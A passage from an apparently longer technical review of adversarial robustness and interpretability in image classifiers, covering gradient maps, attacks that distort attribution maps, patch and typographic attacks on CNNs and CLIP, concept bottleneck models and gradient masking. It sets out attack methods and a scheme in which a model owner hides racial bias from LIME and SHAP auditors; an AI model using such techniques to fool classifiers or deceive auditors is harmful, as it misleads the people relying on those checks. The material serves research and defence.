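Software usually rescales a map to fill the colour range before displaying it, and this discards the gradient's length. An estimate of fragility needs both that length and the margin. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, define the linearised robustness of an input as

$$\tilde\rho(x)=\min_{j\neq c}\frac{f(x)_c-f(x)_j}{\|\nabla f(x)_c-\nabla f(x)_j\|_2},$$

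where $c$ is the class that the model returns. This is the distance that DeepFool estimates in its first step. If one image has a margin of 6 and a gradient length of 12, the boundary is about 0.5 away. Another image with a margin of only 2 but a gradient length of 2 is twice as far from the boundary. The size of the margin alone would have suggested the opposite.

Etmann and colleagues compared the estimate with the smallest perturbations that a strong L2 attack found on 1,000 validation images. The two correlated closely for both an MNIST network and an ImageNet network, so the estimate is a useful first check. But gradient masking can inflate it, as it inflated the CLEVER score, and only an attack can show whether the boundary is that far away.

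### Penalising the input gradient

To a first approximation, an attacker with an L2 budget $\varepsilon$ can raise the loss by $\varepsilon\|\nabla_xL\|_2$. An obvious defence is to train the network to have a shorter gradient. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested this approach, known as input-gradient regularisation. The version called double backpropagation minimises

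$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Ross and Doshi-Velez report that their regularised networks resisted adversarial examples transferred from all the other models they tried. Adversarial examples computed on the regularised networks fooled the other models equally well. People rated the resulting mistakes as more legitimate, meaning the wrong answer was easier to understand. Regularisation also made the gradients easier to interpret as reasons for the predictions.

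The loss gradient can be short even when the decision boundary is close. With two classes and a margin $m$, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, and its gradient has length $\|\nabla m\|_2/(1+e^m)$. If the margin and its gradient both have size 1, multiplying all the scores by ten raises both to 10. The estimated distance to the boundary is still 1, but the length of the loss gradient falls from 0.27 to less than 0.0005. A network can therefore reduce the gradient penalty by becoming more confident, which also makes its gradients less useful to an attacker. This masking cannot explain Ross and Doshi-Velez's transfer results, because those attacks used gradients from other models, but transfer attacks are often weaker than white-box attacks.

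White-box results for the penalty are mixed. Etmann and colleagues used it to train networks with different levels of robustness, which they confirmed with several gradient attacks. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the penalty as a baseline on eight image collections, using 10-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.02. On Caltech101, a set of object photographs, the penalty raised robust accuracy from 38.51% to 71.68%. But it improved on ordinary training in only five of the eight collections, and on one set of wildlife photographs it lowered robust accuracy from 12.13% to 2.90%.

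### Why robust networks have readable gradients

Tsipras and colleagues noticed that adversarially trained networks have gradient maps in which a person can recognise the object, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. Etmann and colleagues explain this using a linear classifier with weights $w$ and no constant term. The distance from an image to the boundary is then

$$\frac{|x\cdot w|}{\|w\|_2}=\|x\|_2\,|\cos\varphi| ,$$

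where $\varphi$ is the angle between the image and the weights. The gradient of a linear classifier is $w$, so for images of equal length, those furthest from the boundary are the ones that most resemble the gradient, or its negative. Etmann and colleagues call this quantity the alignment and define it for any network by replacing $w$ with the gradient of the winning class's score.

The same relation holds for some deep networks. If a ReLU network has no biases (constant terms), doubling the input doubles every score, and each score equals $x\cdot\nabla f(x)$. The linearised robustness is then exactly the alignment between the image and the gradient of the gap between the scores of the two nearest classes. Biases make the relation inexact, because the product of image and gradient no longer accounts for the whole gap.

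To test the idea, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using double backpropagation at different strengths. On both datasets, median alignment rose with median robustness, although on MNIST it eventually levelled off. Across individual images within an MNIST network, alignment and robustness correlated strongly. On ImageNet, no correlation was visible between them at the image level, so a clearer gradient map did not indicate that a photograph was harder to attack.

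Etmann and colleagues attribute the difference to how close to linear the networks were. On MNIST, the part that depends on the product of image and gradient made up most of the score gap until median robustness reached about 2.4, which is also about where alignment levelled off. On ImageNet, a stronger penalty seemed to make the networks more linear as well as more robust, which could explain why median alignment and median robustness rose together.

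Alignment is also an imperfect measure of how well a map explains an answer. It depends on how the image file represents colour, and black areas in an MNIST digit add nothing to the product even if the map marks them as important. A map that copied the photograph would have the highest possible alignment for that image but would contain no information about the model.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that readable gradients can arise without adversarial training. They used randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. When they altered an image to raise the smoothed classifier's score for a chosen class, the image came to resemble that class, whereas with an ordinary network it stayed a grainy version of the original. This supports a general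 link between readable gradients and robustness, but it does not show whether such gradients help make a model robust.

### Training for readable gradients

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse direction by training networks to have readable gradients without showing them any attacked images. For each training image and each class $t$, they chose a target direction $g(x,t)$ that should make the image look more like that class. They then minimised

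$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\sum_t\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f(x)_t,\;g(x,t)\big)\Big],$$

where the cosine is 1 when the gradient points in the target direction. The penalty concerns only the gradient's direction, so a network cannot reduce it just by making its gradients shorter.

The simplest targets pointed from the image towards another image of class $t$ or the average image of that class. Ganz and colleagues also took targets from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. The model estimates which changes would make a noisy image more probable. Subtracting its estimate for images of any class from its estimate for class $t$ gives the direction that makes the image more typical of $t$.

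They tested the networks with AutoAttack. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean | L2 budget 0.5 | L-infinity budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradients aligned with class averages | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Gradients aligned with the diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
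| Adversarial, L-infinity | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Networks with aligned gradients were thus substantially robust, though against each type of attack the network trained for that attack did better. Under a larger L2 budget of 1, the network aligned with the diffusion model kept 30.43% accuracy, compared with 18.81% for the one trained adversarially at a budget of 0.5. AutoAttack includes a query attack, so masked gradients probably do not explain the whole effect. When Ganz and colleagues added alignment to TRADES, robust accuracy under the L-infinity attack rose from 43.54% to 45.78%.

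Robust accuracy depends heavily on the choice of target direction. On a vision transformer, class averages gave 13.73% robust accuracy under the L2 attack and 0.17% under the L-infinity attack. The diffusion model's targets gave 61.02% and 22.1%, with higher clean accuracy than ordinary training.

These results show that this training method can make a network more robust, but not whether readable gradients cause the improvement. A target that points from the image to a class average changes only slowly as the image changes, so training towards it may also make the gradient smoother. A fair control would use equally smooth targets with no visual meaning. If networks trained on those were just as robust, readability would be a by-product. Ganz and colleagues also judge readability by looking at large targeted perturbations, because they know of no accepted measure. They found that stronger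 alignment training produced more recognisable changes and more robustness, but smoothness could have increased too.

### Changing the map while the answer stays the same

An attacker may want to change the explanation instead of the prediction. According to Chen and colleagues, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) that imperceptible perturbations could drastically distort an image's attribution map without changing the prediction. In general terms, such an attacker looks for

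$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\|E(x+\delta)-E(x)\| \quad\text{while}\quad \arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c=\arg\max_c f(x)_c .$$

This could mislead a doctor who uses a correct diagnosis to decide on treatment and looks at the map to find the cause.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, trace the weakness to curvature. A function of two features shows how this works:

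$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+\tfrac{\kappa}{2}x_2^2 .$$

A small change to the input can change a gradient map substantially while barely changing the model's score. For example, the score $f(x) = x_1 + \kappa x_2^2/2$ has gradient $(1,0)$ at the origin, so a gradient map gives all the credit to the first feature. A step of length $t$ along the second feature changes the gradient by $\kappa t$ but the score by only $\kappa t^2/2$. With $\kappa=100$ and $t=0.03$, the gradient becomes $(1,3)$ and the second feature receives three quarters of the credit, while the score rises by only 0.045.

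Their remedy is smoothing. In the example, reducing $\kappa$ to 10 limits the second feature's share to 23% after the same step. In a network, one can replace each ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, with softplus, $\ln(1+e^{\beta z})/\beta$, whose slope changes gradually. The second derivative of softplus never exceeds $\beta/4$, so a smaller $\beta$ makes the gradient steadier. But if the smoothing applies only to the explanation, the map describes a slightly different network from the one that makes the predictions.

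Some attacks on attribution maps need no gradients. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, assume only that an attacker can see the model's predictions and explanations. The attacker takes the class with the second-highest score for the original image and finds a second image that the model assigns to that class with high confidence. The attacker then computes a map for the second image, selects the pixels with the highest positive scores in that map, and blends their values faintly into the original image.

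Pesce and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet, measuring the total absolute change in each map as a percentage of the original map's total. When they blended in 20% of the positively scored values at a weight of 0.03, the gradient maps of a ResNet-18 changed by 56.4% on average, while the model's confidence in its original answer changed by about 1.5 percentage points. For a vision transformer, the figures were 57.7% and 0.9 points.

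Random noise was nearly as effective as the attack on the ResNet-18. At the same settings, it changed the gradient maps by 45.7% and the confidence by 0.6 points. At a weight of 0.06, the changes were 58.3% and 1.3 points, about the same as the attack caused at half the weight. On the vision transformer, the attack was much more effective than equally weighted noise, which changed the maps by only 30.3% at a weight of 0.03. On the ResNet-18, then, even accidental disturbances could change the maps considerably, so it is worth recomputing a map for a few slightly noisy copies of the image before relying on it.

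Kindermans and colleagues changed explanations by adding a constant shift to the input and adjusting the network's bias to cancel it. In a linear model, replacing $x$ with $x+a$ and $b$ with $b-w\cdot a$ leaves every prediction unchanged. The gradient is still $w$, but a method that multiplies the gradient by the input gives $w_i(x_i+a_i)$ instead of $w_ix_i$. Integrated gradients change in the same way if the baseline does not shift with the data.

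### Models built to deceive an explanation

The owner of a model can also deceive the people who inspect it. LIME and SHAP query a model with altered inputs, and these often look unlike real data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, used this difference to construct a model that behaves in two ways:

$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

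Here $f$ is a biased model and $\psi$ is a harmless one that uses features unrelated to the sensitive attribute. The owner generates altered copies of real records, as LIME and SHAP do, and trains a detector to distinguish them from the originals. The finished model makes biased decisions about real people, but the explanation mostly describes $\psi$.

Chauhan and colleagues repeated the experiment on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with race as the sensitive attribute. Both LIME and SHAP identified race as the most important feature of the openly biased model. For the deceptive models, both methods assigned that importance to unrelated features instead. How well the deception worked depended on the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of altered records it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. LIME failed abruptly when the score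 reached about 0.75, while SHAP failed more gradually, starting at around 0.5.

Chauhan and colleagues proposed multiplying each feature's LIME and SHAP scores. The combination identified the sensitive feature reliably over a wider range of detector scores than either method alone. But they tested it only against detectors built for LIME or SHAP separately, and they say that a fair test would need a detector built for the combination. Because the product is zero whenever either score is zero, a model that completely hid race from one method would also hide it from the combination.

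### Checking that a map depends on the model

A map can also fail without anyone interfering. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and computing the map again. If the map stays much the same, it cannot depend on what the original network learned. An edge detector would fail this test because it outlines a dog in a photograph the same way whichever network is being examined.

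Maps should also depend on the training labels, so a network that has memorised randomly shuffled labels should produce different maps from one that learned the correct labels. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier work found that among gradient-based methods only plain gradients and Grad-CAM pass such checks. Passing shows that a map depends on the model, but not that it gives the right reasons for a prediction. Plain gradients change greatly under slight noise, even though they pass.

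### Feeding explanations back into training

If attribution maps show that a model relies on the wrong parts of an image, training could discourage that reliance. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (Wang, Nayyem and colleagues, 2026) uses LIME to do this. The method flags an image feature as spurious if its LIME score is high but not supported by a reference network's map, if its input gradient is large, or if its LIME score varies widely when the image changes slightly. Training then masks the flagged features, penalises their gradients and adds gradient-sign adversarial examples. The procedure repeats with new maps until robustness stops improving.

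On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.03 (close to the usual 8/255), accuracy under the gradient-sign attack rose from 21.95% to 50.05%. Under PGD with a budget of 0.01, it rose from 44.06% to 71.41%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under the corresponding PGD attack rose from 23.06% to 41.96%.

It is unclear how much LIME contributed to these gains, because gradient-sign training alone improves robustness to small perturbations, and Wang and colleagues report no comparison with a network that had this training but no LIME guidance. Under PGD with a budget of 0.01, the network classified 84.81% of artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly but only 71.41% of uncorrupted ones, even though corruption should make the task harder. On foggy images with a budget of 0.03, its accuracy was 57.48% under the one-step attack but only 2.01% under PGD, so strong results against one-step attacks do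 not reliably carry over to stronger attacks.

Wang and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the perturbation needed to fool the network, but the calculation omits the gradient at the flagged features. An attacker can change those features too, so the bound is not guaranteed to hold.

In March 2026, Chen and colleagues published a method that combines explanations with PGD training. One part of the loss penalizes changes in the predictions and Grad-CAM maps under attack. Another compares the Grad-CAM map with a guide that marks the important regions, in this case a greyscale copy of the image. A third part uses blends of two images from the same class and penalizes differences between the blended image's map and a blend of the two original images' maps.

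They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on each of the eight collections. Under PGD with a budget of 0.02, the method had the highest robust accuracy on all of them. It reached 98.23% on Caltech101, compared with 77.43% for the next-best method, and 55.66% on LabelMe, another set of object photographs, compared with 7.31%. The main comparison did not include standard PGD training, so these margins do not measure how much the explanations added.

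Chen and colleagues' tests that removed one part of the loss are more informative. Removing the guide left robust accuracy the same or higher on six of the eight datasets and raised the average from about 56.5% to 58.1%. Robust accuracy fell to 11.32% on LabelMe and from 42.40% to 4.35% on one of the wildlife datasets when the adversarial part was removed. Most of the robustness seems to come from adversarial training. The version without the guide still included the other explanation terms, so the tests do not rule out a benefit from those.

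Chen and colleagues recommend the guide mainly because it improves explanations. They measure this by comprehensiveness, the fall in predicted probability after removing the highlighted region, and sufficiency, the fall after keeping only that region. Good explanations have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency scores. Adding the guide improved comprehensiveness on four of the eight collections and sufficiency on only two, so the overall benefit is doubtful. A greyscale copy is a crude guide because it marks bright areas as important whether or not they belong to the object. With human-drawn masks instead, clean accuracy on photographs from an unfamiliar source, SUN09, rose from 39.04% to 45.44%.

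Neither paper reports an adaptive attack on its own defence. Wang and colleagues used the gradient-sign attack and PGD. Chen and colleagues added a gradient-sign attack with momentum and an attack based on a diffusion model. Both defences produce an ordinary classifier, so white-box PGD can attack the network directly, with no extra component to bypass. However, gradient penalties or one-step training may have masked the gradients. AutoAttack, PGD with more steps from several starting points, and a query attack would help test for this.

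### From a map to a diagnosis

A gradient map shows, for a single input, which small changes would move the score fastest. Together with the margin and the gradient's length, it gives a rough estimate of how large a perturbation the model can withstand. An attack should then test that estimate, because a readable map is not evidence that the model is robust on any particular image.

A map can also suggest that a model relies on the wrong part of an image, but confirming this requires changing the input. If the map for a photograph of a dog highlights the grass, an investigator can replace only the grass with sand and see whether the model's answer changes. Covering the grass with a grey patch is a weaker test, because the result doesn't look like a real photograph and the model may react to the patch itself. The comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores have the same problem when computing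 them involves removing parts of an image.

Showing why a model is robust requires changing how it is trained. Robust networks may have clear attribution maps because robustness produces them, or because something else produces both. To test a suspected cause, researchers have to train otherwise identical networks with and without it and attack them in the same way, as Ganz and colleagues did with their alignment penalty.

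An attribution map cannot show that a model ignores a feature. To test whether the deceptive COMPAS model used race, an auditor could change the race in a defendant's record and see whether the decision changed, but the detector might switch to the harmless model if the edited record looked artificial. Comparing real defendants who differ in race but are otherwise closely matched would avoid triggering the detector. An auditor with access to the model itself could look for the detector directly.

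## Finding failures from a network's internal features

An attribution map explains a network's answer for one image, so it can reveal a failure only if someone already has an image that triggers it. Researchers can instead start from a feature inside the network. They work out what the feature responds to, predict an input on which it will lead the network to a wrong answer, and build that input to test the prediction. This kind of work may explain a known failure, predict a new one, or help repair one, but success at one of these tasks doesn't imply success at the others.

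### Activation atlases

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, studied InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Each layer of this network computes a vector of activations for every patch of an image. The researchers ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network and kept one randomly chosen vector from each. They used an algorithm to place the vectors on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They then divided the map into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell and generated a picture for each cell that would produce roughly that average. Neighbouring pictures in the atlas show related things, such as types of fur, or water shading into beach.

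To connect the pictures to the network's answers, they estimated how much an activation vector $h$ supports class $c$ as

$$h\cdot\nabla_h f(x)_c ,$$

which multiplies the gradient of the class score by the activations. They then compared pairs of similar classes by plotting the difference between the two estimates. In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", one picture on the shark side looked partly like a baseball. Carter and colleagues inferred that the network used one feature for both red stitching and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If so, a baseball should make a whale look more like a shark to the network. They pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball it changed to "baseball".

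Two other comparisons suggested that the network used a steam locomotive feature to recognise a scuba diver's air tank, and that noodles helped it tell a wok from a frying pan. For each comparison, Carter and colleagues tried ten patches on 1,000 training images. The patches produced the intended wrong answer in about 40% of images, or about 50% when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. They also pasted in patches of random noise to check that the objects did more than cover up the original animal or pan.

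The atlas therefore let Carter and colleagues predict failures that nobody had been looking for. But they tested only one network, and they say many class comparisons reveal no such patch. An atlas also shows only activations that occur in the sampled images, so it helps little with new combinations of features.

### Words on objects

CLIP is a family of OpenAI models that learn to match images with their captions. A user can turn CLIP into a classifier by supplying a list of labels in ordinary language. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in CLIP's vision network that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and written words. One neuron responds to Spider-Man in costume, to comic-book drawings of him and to the word "spider". The researchers judged 76% of 50 sampled neurons to be interpretable. Another 18% responded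 to several unrelated things, as neurons in a layer with superposition might.

If written words activate the same neurons as objects, a word written on an object should change how the model classifies it. When Goh and colleagues wrote "iPod" eight times across a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes the same error with a picture of an apple and a handwritten "iPod" note.

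This prediction did not strictly require the neurons. According to the article's contribution notes, Alec Radford noticed that CLIP was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks once the team knew that it used text to classify images. Another test depends more on a particular neuron. OpenAI describes a "finance" neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". Adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank, although the added text doesn't name that class. OpenAI got the idea for this input from the neuron, whose responses also explain the mistake.

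### Attacks that people can describe

Pixel perturbations usually look like noise, so people learn little from them about what a network has got wrong. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, changed the internal activations of an image generator instead of the pixels. The generator turns the changed activations into a patch, which they paste into photographs. In simplified notation, they look for the change $\delta$ that solves

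$$\min_\delta\;\mathbb E_{x,t,l}\Big[L\big(A(x,\delta,t,l),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)+L_{\text{reg}}\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $A$ is the photograph $x$ with the patch at a random location $l$ after a random transformation $t$, and $L_{\text{reg}}$ penalises noise-like patterns. Averaging over many photographs and locations favours patches that work in general. The patches tend to contain recognisable shapes because the generator was trained on real images.

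Patches that made a ResNet-50 classify bees as flies contained coloured circles. This suggested that the network treats a bee with colourful balls as a fly, but the patches might have worked through a hidden pattern in their pixels. Casper and colleagues tested the idea with a traffic light, a natural object that has coloured circles. With the traffic light in one photograph, the network went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly". They tried at most ten natural objects for most of the class pairs and display the six photographs out of 50 in which confidence in the target class rose most. The examples show that such failures exist but not how common they are.

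The features that this attack changes belong to the generator. The attack uses the classifier only to compute a loss and its gradient, as PGD does, and a person then interprets the patch. The follow-up does use the classifier's own features. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated the choice of natural object in four steps:

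1. Generate ten synthetic patches that make one class look like another.
2. Record the classifier's activations in its second-to-last layer for these patches and for 265,457 natural images.
3. Select the 300 natural images whose activations are most similar to those of a synthetic patch, leaving out any that the classifier already associates with the target class.
4. Paste all 300 into photographs of the source class and keep the ten that raise confidence in the target class most.

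The method found working patches for all nine earlier pasted-object attacks on ImageNet classifiers that its creators knew of. They then ran it on 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes, which gave 50,000 natural patches, and 3,451 of these caused the intended error in at least half of the photographs. Some of the failures probably come from biased training data. For example, a pasted cat makes the network classify an envelope as a carton, perhaps because cats often sit in boxes. Others seem to come from features that serve two purposes, as when black and white birds lead to the label "killer whale".

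The method was much less successful with unrelated classes. In attempts to make clothing look like traffic objects to the network, only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the photographs, although the synthetic patches usually did. The network's response to a synthetic patch may therefore depend on details that no natural object in the collection shares. *Adversarial Doodles* (2023) takes a different approach to finding attacks that people can describe. It uses shapes that still fool the classifier when a person draws them by hand.

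### Inside a fine-tuned vision transformer

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside a transformer when training makes it more reliable, whereas the pasted-object tests looked for failures in convolutional networks. They fine-tuned separate copies of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, on 10,000 images with Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise at one of three strengths. They then tested the copies on 1,000 new images.

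Gao and colleagues call this adversarial fine-tuning, but blur and noise are ordinary corruptions, so the study does not test whether the fine-tuned copies resist worst-case perturbations.

Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%. The share of images with the correct class among the top ten answers rose less, from 90.3% to 95.4%, so the original model often ranked the correct class in the top ten but not first. Training on either blur or noise hardly changed accuracy on the other. Accuracy on unaltered images also stayed about the same.

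**Reading predictions layer by layer.** A vision transformer carries an extra vector, the class token, through all its layers, and its classifier computes the final scores from that vector. Gao and colleagues applied the same classifier to the class token after every layer:

$$p^{(l)}=\text{softmax}\big(\text{head}(c^{(l)})\big),$$

where $c^{(l)}$ is the class token after layer $l$ and "head" is the final classifier. This gives the answer that the model would return if it stopped at layer $l$. The copies trained on the strongest corruption began with about the same probability for the correct class as the other models, then overtook them in the middle to late layers. Among images for which a model ranked the correct class first at some layer, this happened earlier after fine-tuning, and the effect was larger for blur than for noise.

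The fine-tuned models may recognise objects in earlier layers, or fine-tuning may only have made those layers compatible with the classifier, which was built for the last layer. An early layer of the original model may already hold the same information in a form that this classifier cannot use. Training a new linear classifier for each layer of each model would help to separate these possibilities. The comparison could also cover different images for each model, since a fine-tuned model reaches the correct answer on more of them.

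**Attention entropy.** At each layer, a transformer updates each patch's vector by taking a weighted average over all patches. The Shannon entropy of these attention weights is high when a patch draws evenly on many others and low when it draws on only a few. Gao and colleagues averaged the entropy over each layer and compared clean images with their corrupted copies. On blurred images, the difference was largest in the original model. On noisy images, the original model differed from the others mainly in layers 2 to 5.

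The paper suggests that training on blur may help a model focus on specific patches, but it interprets the sign of the difference inconsistently. It first takes a negative value to mean more concentrated attention on the corrupted image, and later takes a high value to mean this. The attention patterns did change, but because of this inconsistency it's unclear whether they became more or less concentrated.

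Gao and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the output of the second-to-last layer, using both clean and corrupted images. For each test image, they measured the cosine similarity between the autoencoder's feature activations on the clean and blurred versions. The similarities were distributed almost identically in the original model and in the copy trained on the strongest blur. Gao and colleagues conclude that the improvement may not depend on fundamental changes in the model's representations.

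The measurement doesn't fully support this conclusion, because it compares two versions of an image inside one model and not the features of the two models. Fine-tuning could have replaced many features even if blur still disturbed them by the same amount. The result is still a little surprising, since accuracy on blurred images rose by ten points while the features became no more stable. The gain may come from the last layer and the classifier, or from a few features that distinguish similar classes but hardly affect the overall similarity. Running one autoencoder on both models would test directly whether they use the same features.

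None of these measurements shows what caused the improvement. A more direct test would be to copy the activations of one middle layer from the fine-tuned model into the original, image by image, and measure how much of the ten-point gain this reproduces. Gao and colleagues leave it to future work to isolate and control the differences experimentally.

### Models that predict through named concepts

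Sparse autoencoders look for features after training, and people then have to work out what they mean. A concept bottleneck model, a design that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, has named features from the start. One part of the network, $f$, estimates from the image how far each of $K$ concepts applies, such as "curved beak" or "striped wing". The other part computes the class scores from these estimates alone:

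$$c=f(x)\in[0,1]^K,\qquad \text{scores}=Wc+b .$$

A person can inspect the concepts behind an answer, correct one that is wrong and see whether the answer changes. An attacker can likewise see which concepts would have to change to alter the answer. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, May 2026) calculates the smallest such change. Because the scores are linear in the concepts, the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary is in the direction of the difference between the two classes' rows of $W$, as in any linear classifier. Sridhar's motivating example is a hawk that is classified as a crane when "curved beak" changes to "straight beak". But the smallest change alters every concept whose weights differ between the classes, so the result may not look like one plausible mistake.

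Sridhar trained models to recognise 15 bird species from 312 concepts, and added a term to the loss that rewards a larger minimum change. The results depend strongly on the weight of this term:

| Weight of the added term | Accuracy | Average concept change needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
| 0.300 | 54.9% | 49,129,937 |

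The increase from 0.46 to over 4,200 and the accuracy loss of at most 2.2% reported in the abstract come from different settings. At Sridhar's recommended setting of 0.083, accuracy falls by two points and the average change needed is 14.30.

The largest values are also a warning sign. Each concept value lies between 0 and 1, so no two sets of 312 values can be further apart than $\sqrt{312}$, about 17.7. If an image needs a change of 4,000 to move from one class to another, no possible set of values would move it, and the model ranks one class above the other whatever the concepts are. Its explanation then no longer affects the choice between those two classes, which would fit the fall in accuracy.

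An attacker can usually change the concepts only by changing the pixels. Sridhar argues that protection against concept changes therefore also protects against pixel changes, because a concept change of length $d$ requires a pixel change of at least $d/L$, where $L$ is the steepest rate at which the concepts respond to the pixels. The bound is correct but may be very weak. If $L$ were 1,000, it would guarantee only that a concept change of 14.30 requires a pixel change of at least 0.0143. Sridhar also shows two albatross photographs in which altering the pixels changed the ordinary model's answer but not the protected model's. Accuracy on the whole test set under a pixel attack would be much better evidence of a repair.

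### Comparison with an ordinary search for failures

Attacks can also find failures without interpreting the network, so it is useful to compare a method that uses internal features with a search that has the same time and computing power but uses only inputs and outputs.

| Study | Explains a known behaviour | Predicts new failures | Repairs them | Comparison with ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
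| Carter and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Says that optimised patches are far more reliable |
| Goh and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Casper and colleagues (2021) | No | Yes | Partly | Only with another interpretation method |
| Casper and colleagues (2022) | Partly | Yes, automatically | No | Argues that it is cheaper |
| Gao and colleagues | Partly | No | Fine-tuning helped, but before the interpretation | None |
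| Sridhar | No | Yes, in concept space | Claimed, with weak evidence | None |

The 2021 paper is marked "partly" for repair because it reported that adversarial training helped against feature-level attacks in general. It did not use the finding about bees and traffic lights to correct that specific error.

The 2022 paper reasonably argues that selecting candidate images first saves computation. Pasting all 265,457 natural images into 50 photographs would take about 13 million classifications for each pair of classes. Testing the 300 selected images takes 15,000, plus the computation needed to train the synthetic patches. This saving doesn't establish whether the internal features are a good way to select candidates. As a control, Casper and colleagues used patches cut from photographs of the target class, and 10.4% of those worked at least half of the time, compared with 6.9% of the selected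 patches. That control is demanding, since a piece of a real shark is good evidence for "shark". Testing 300 randomly chosen images the same way would show more directly what the features add.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, compared interpretation tools more strictly by planting the faults themselves. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 so that 12 triggers caused specific errors. For example, a smiley-face patch made it label the picture "bullfrog", and a fork anywhere in the picture made the label "cicada" more likely. Nine tools then generated pictures meant to reveal the triggers. For each tool, 100 people tried to identify the right trigger from its pictures, choosing among eight options, which gave them a 12.5% chance of guessing correctly.

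No single tool led people to the right trigger more than half of the time on average. Feature-level attacks and the automated search for natural patches were among the best tools, but none worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole image. Attribution maps did badly at the related task of locating a trigger within an image, even when Casper and colleagues supplied images that contained it. Most of the 16 methods struggled to do better than a simple edge detector.

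Casper and colleagues picked the ten neurons in the second-to-last layer that most increased the score of the wrong class, and generated pictures for each. These pictures helped people less than pictures generated for the class score itself, probably because the network detects a trigger through several neurons together. The benchmark did not include sparse autoencoders, which are meant to find such combinations and might do better. It used planted faults, which may be easier to find than natural ones because networks tend to learn them unusually strongly.

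The benchmark ranks interpretation tools against each other but does not compare them with ordinary testing. Two teams could make that comparison by examining the same unfamiliar model for the same amount of time, one with access to its internal features and the other with access only to its inputs, outputs and gradients. Each team would describe the failures it expected, and a third party would count how many of the descriptions held on new images.

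## How robustness is measured and overestimated

A single adversarial example proves that a model can fail, but a failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness, because the attack may have stopped too early, followed a useless gradient or maximised an unsuitable loss. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, whereas a defender has to show that no method can. An attack therefore gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and many published figures have turned out to be far too high.

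Running an attack for longer tests only whether more steps of that attack lower accuracy, not whether a different attack would. In *MemLoss* (2025), which proposes a variant of adversarial training, a network kept 52.23% accuracy after 40 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) and 52.10% after 1,000. The paper takes this as evidence that the attack had reached full strength. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a CIFAR-10 network that kept 89.48% accuracy under 100 steps of an improved PGD, but accuracy fell to zero when they changed the loss that the attack maximised.

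### Gradient masking

The design of some defences makes gradients useless for finding adversarial examples, even though the examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues call this masking "obfuscated gradients". They distinguish three kinds and give a way around each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step without a usable derivative. The staircase function that defeated the CLEVER score is an example. Suppose that a defence passes each image through a cleaning step $g$ before the classifier $f$, and that $g(x)\approx x$. The attacker computes the output as usual but pretends that $g$ changes nothing when computing the gradient:

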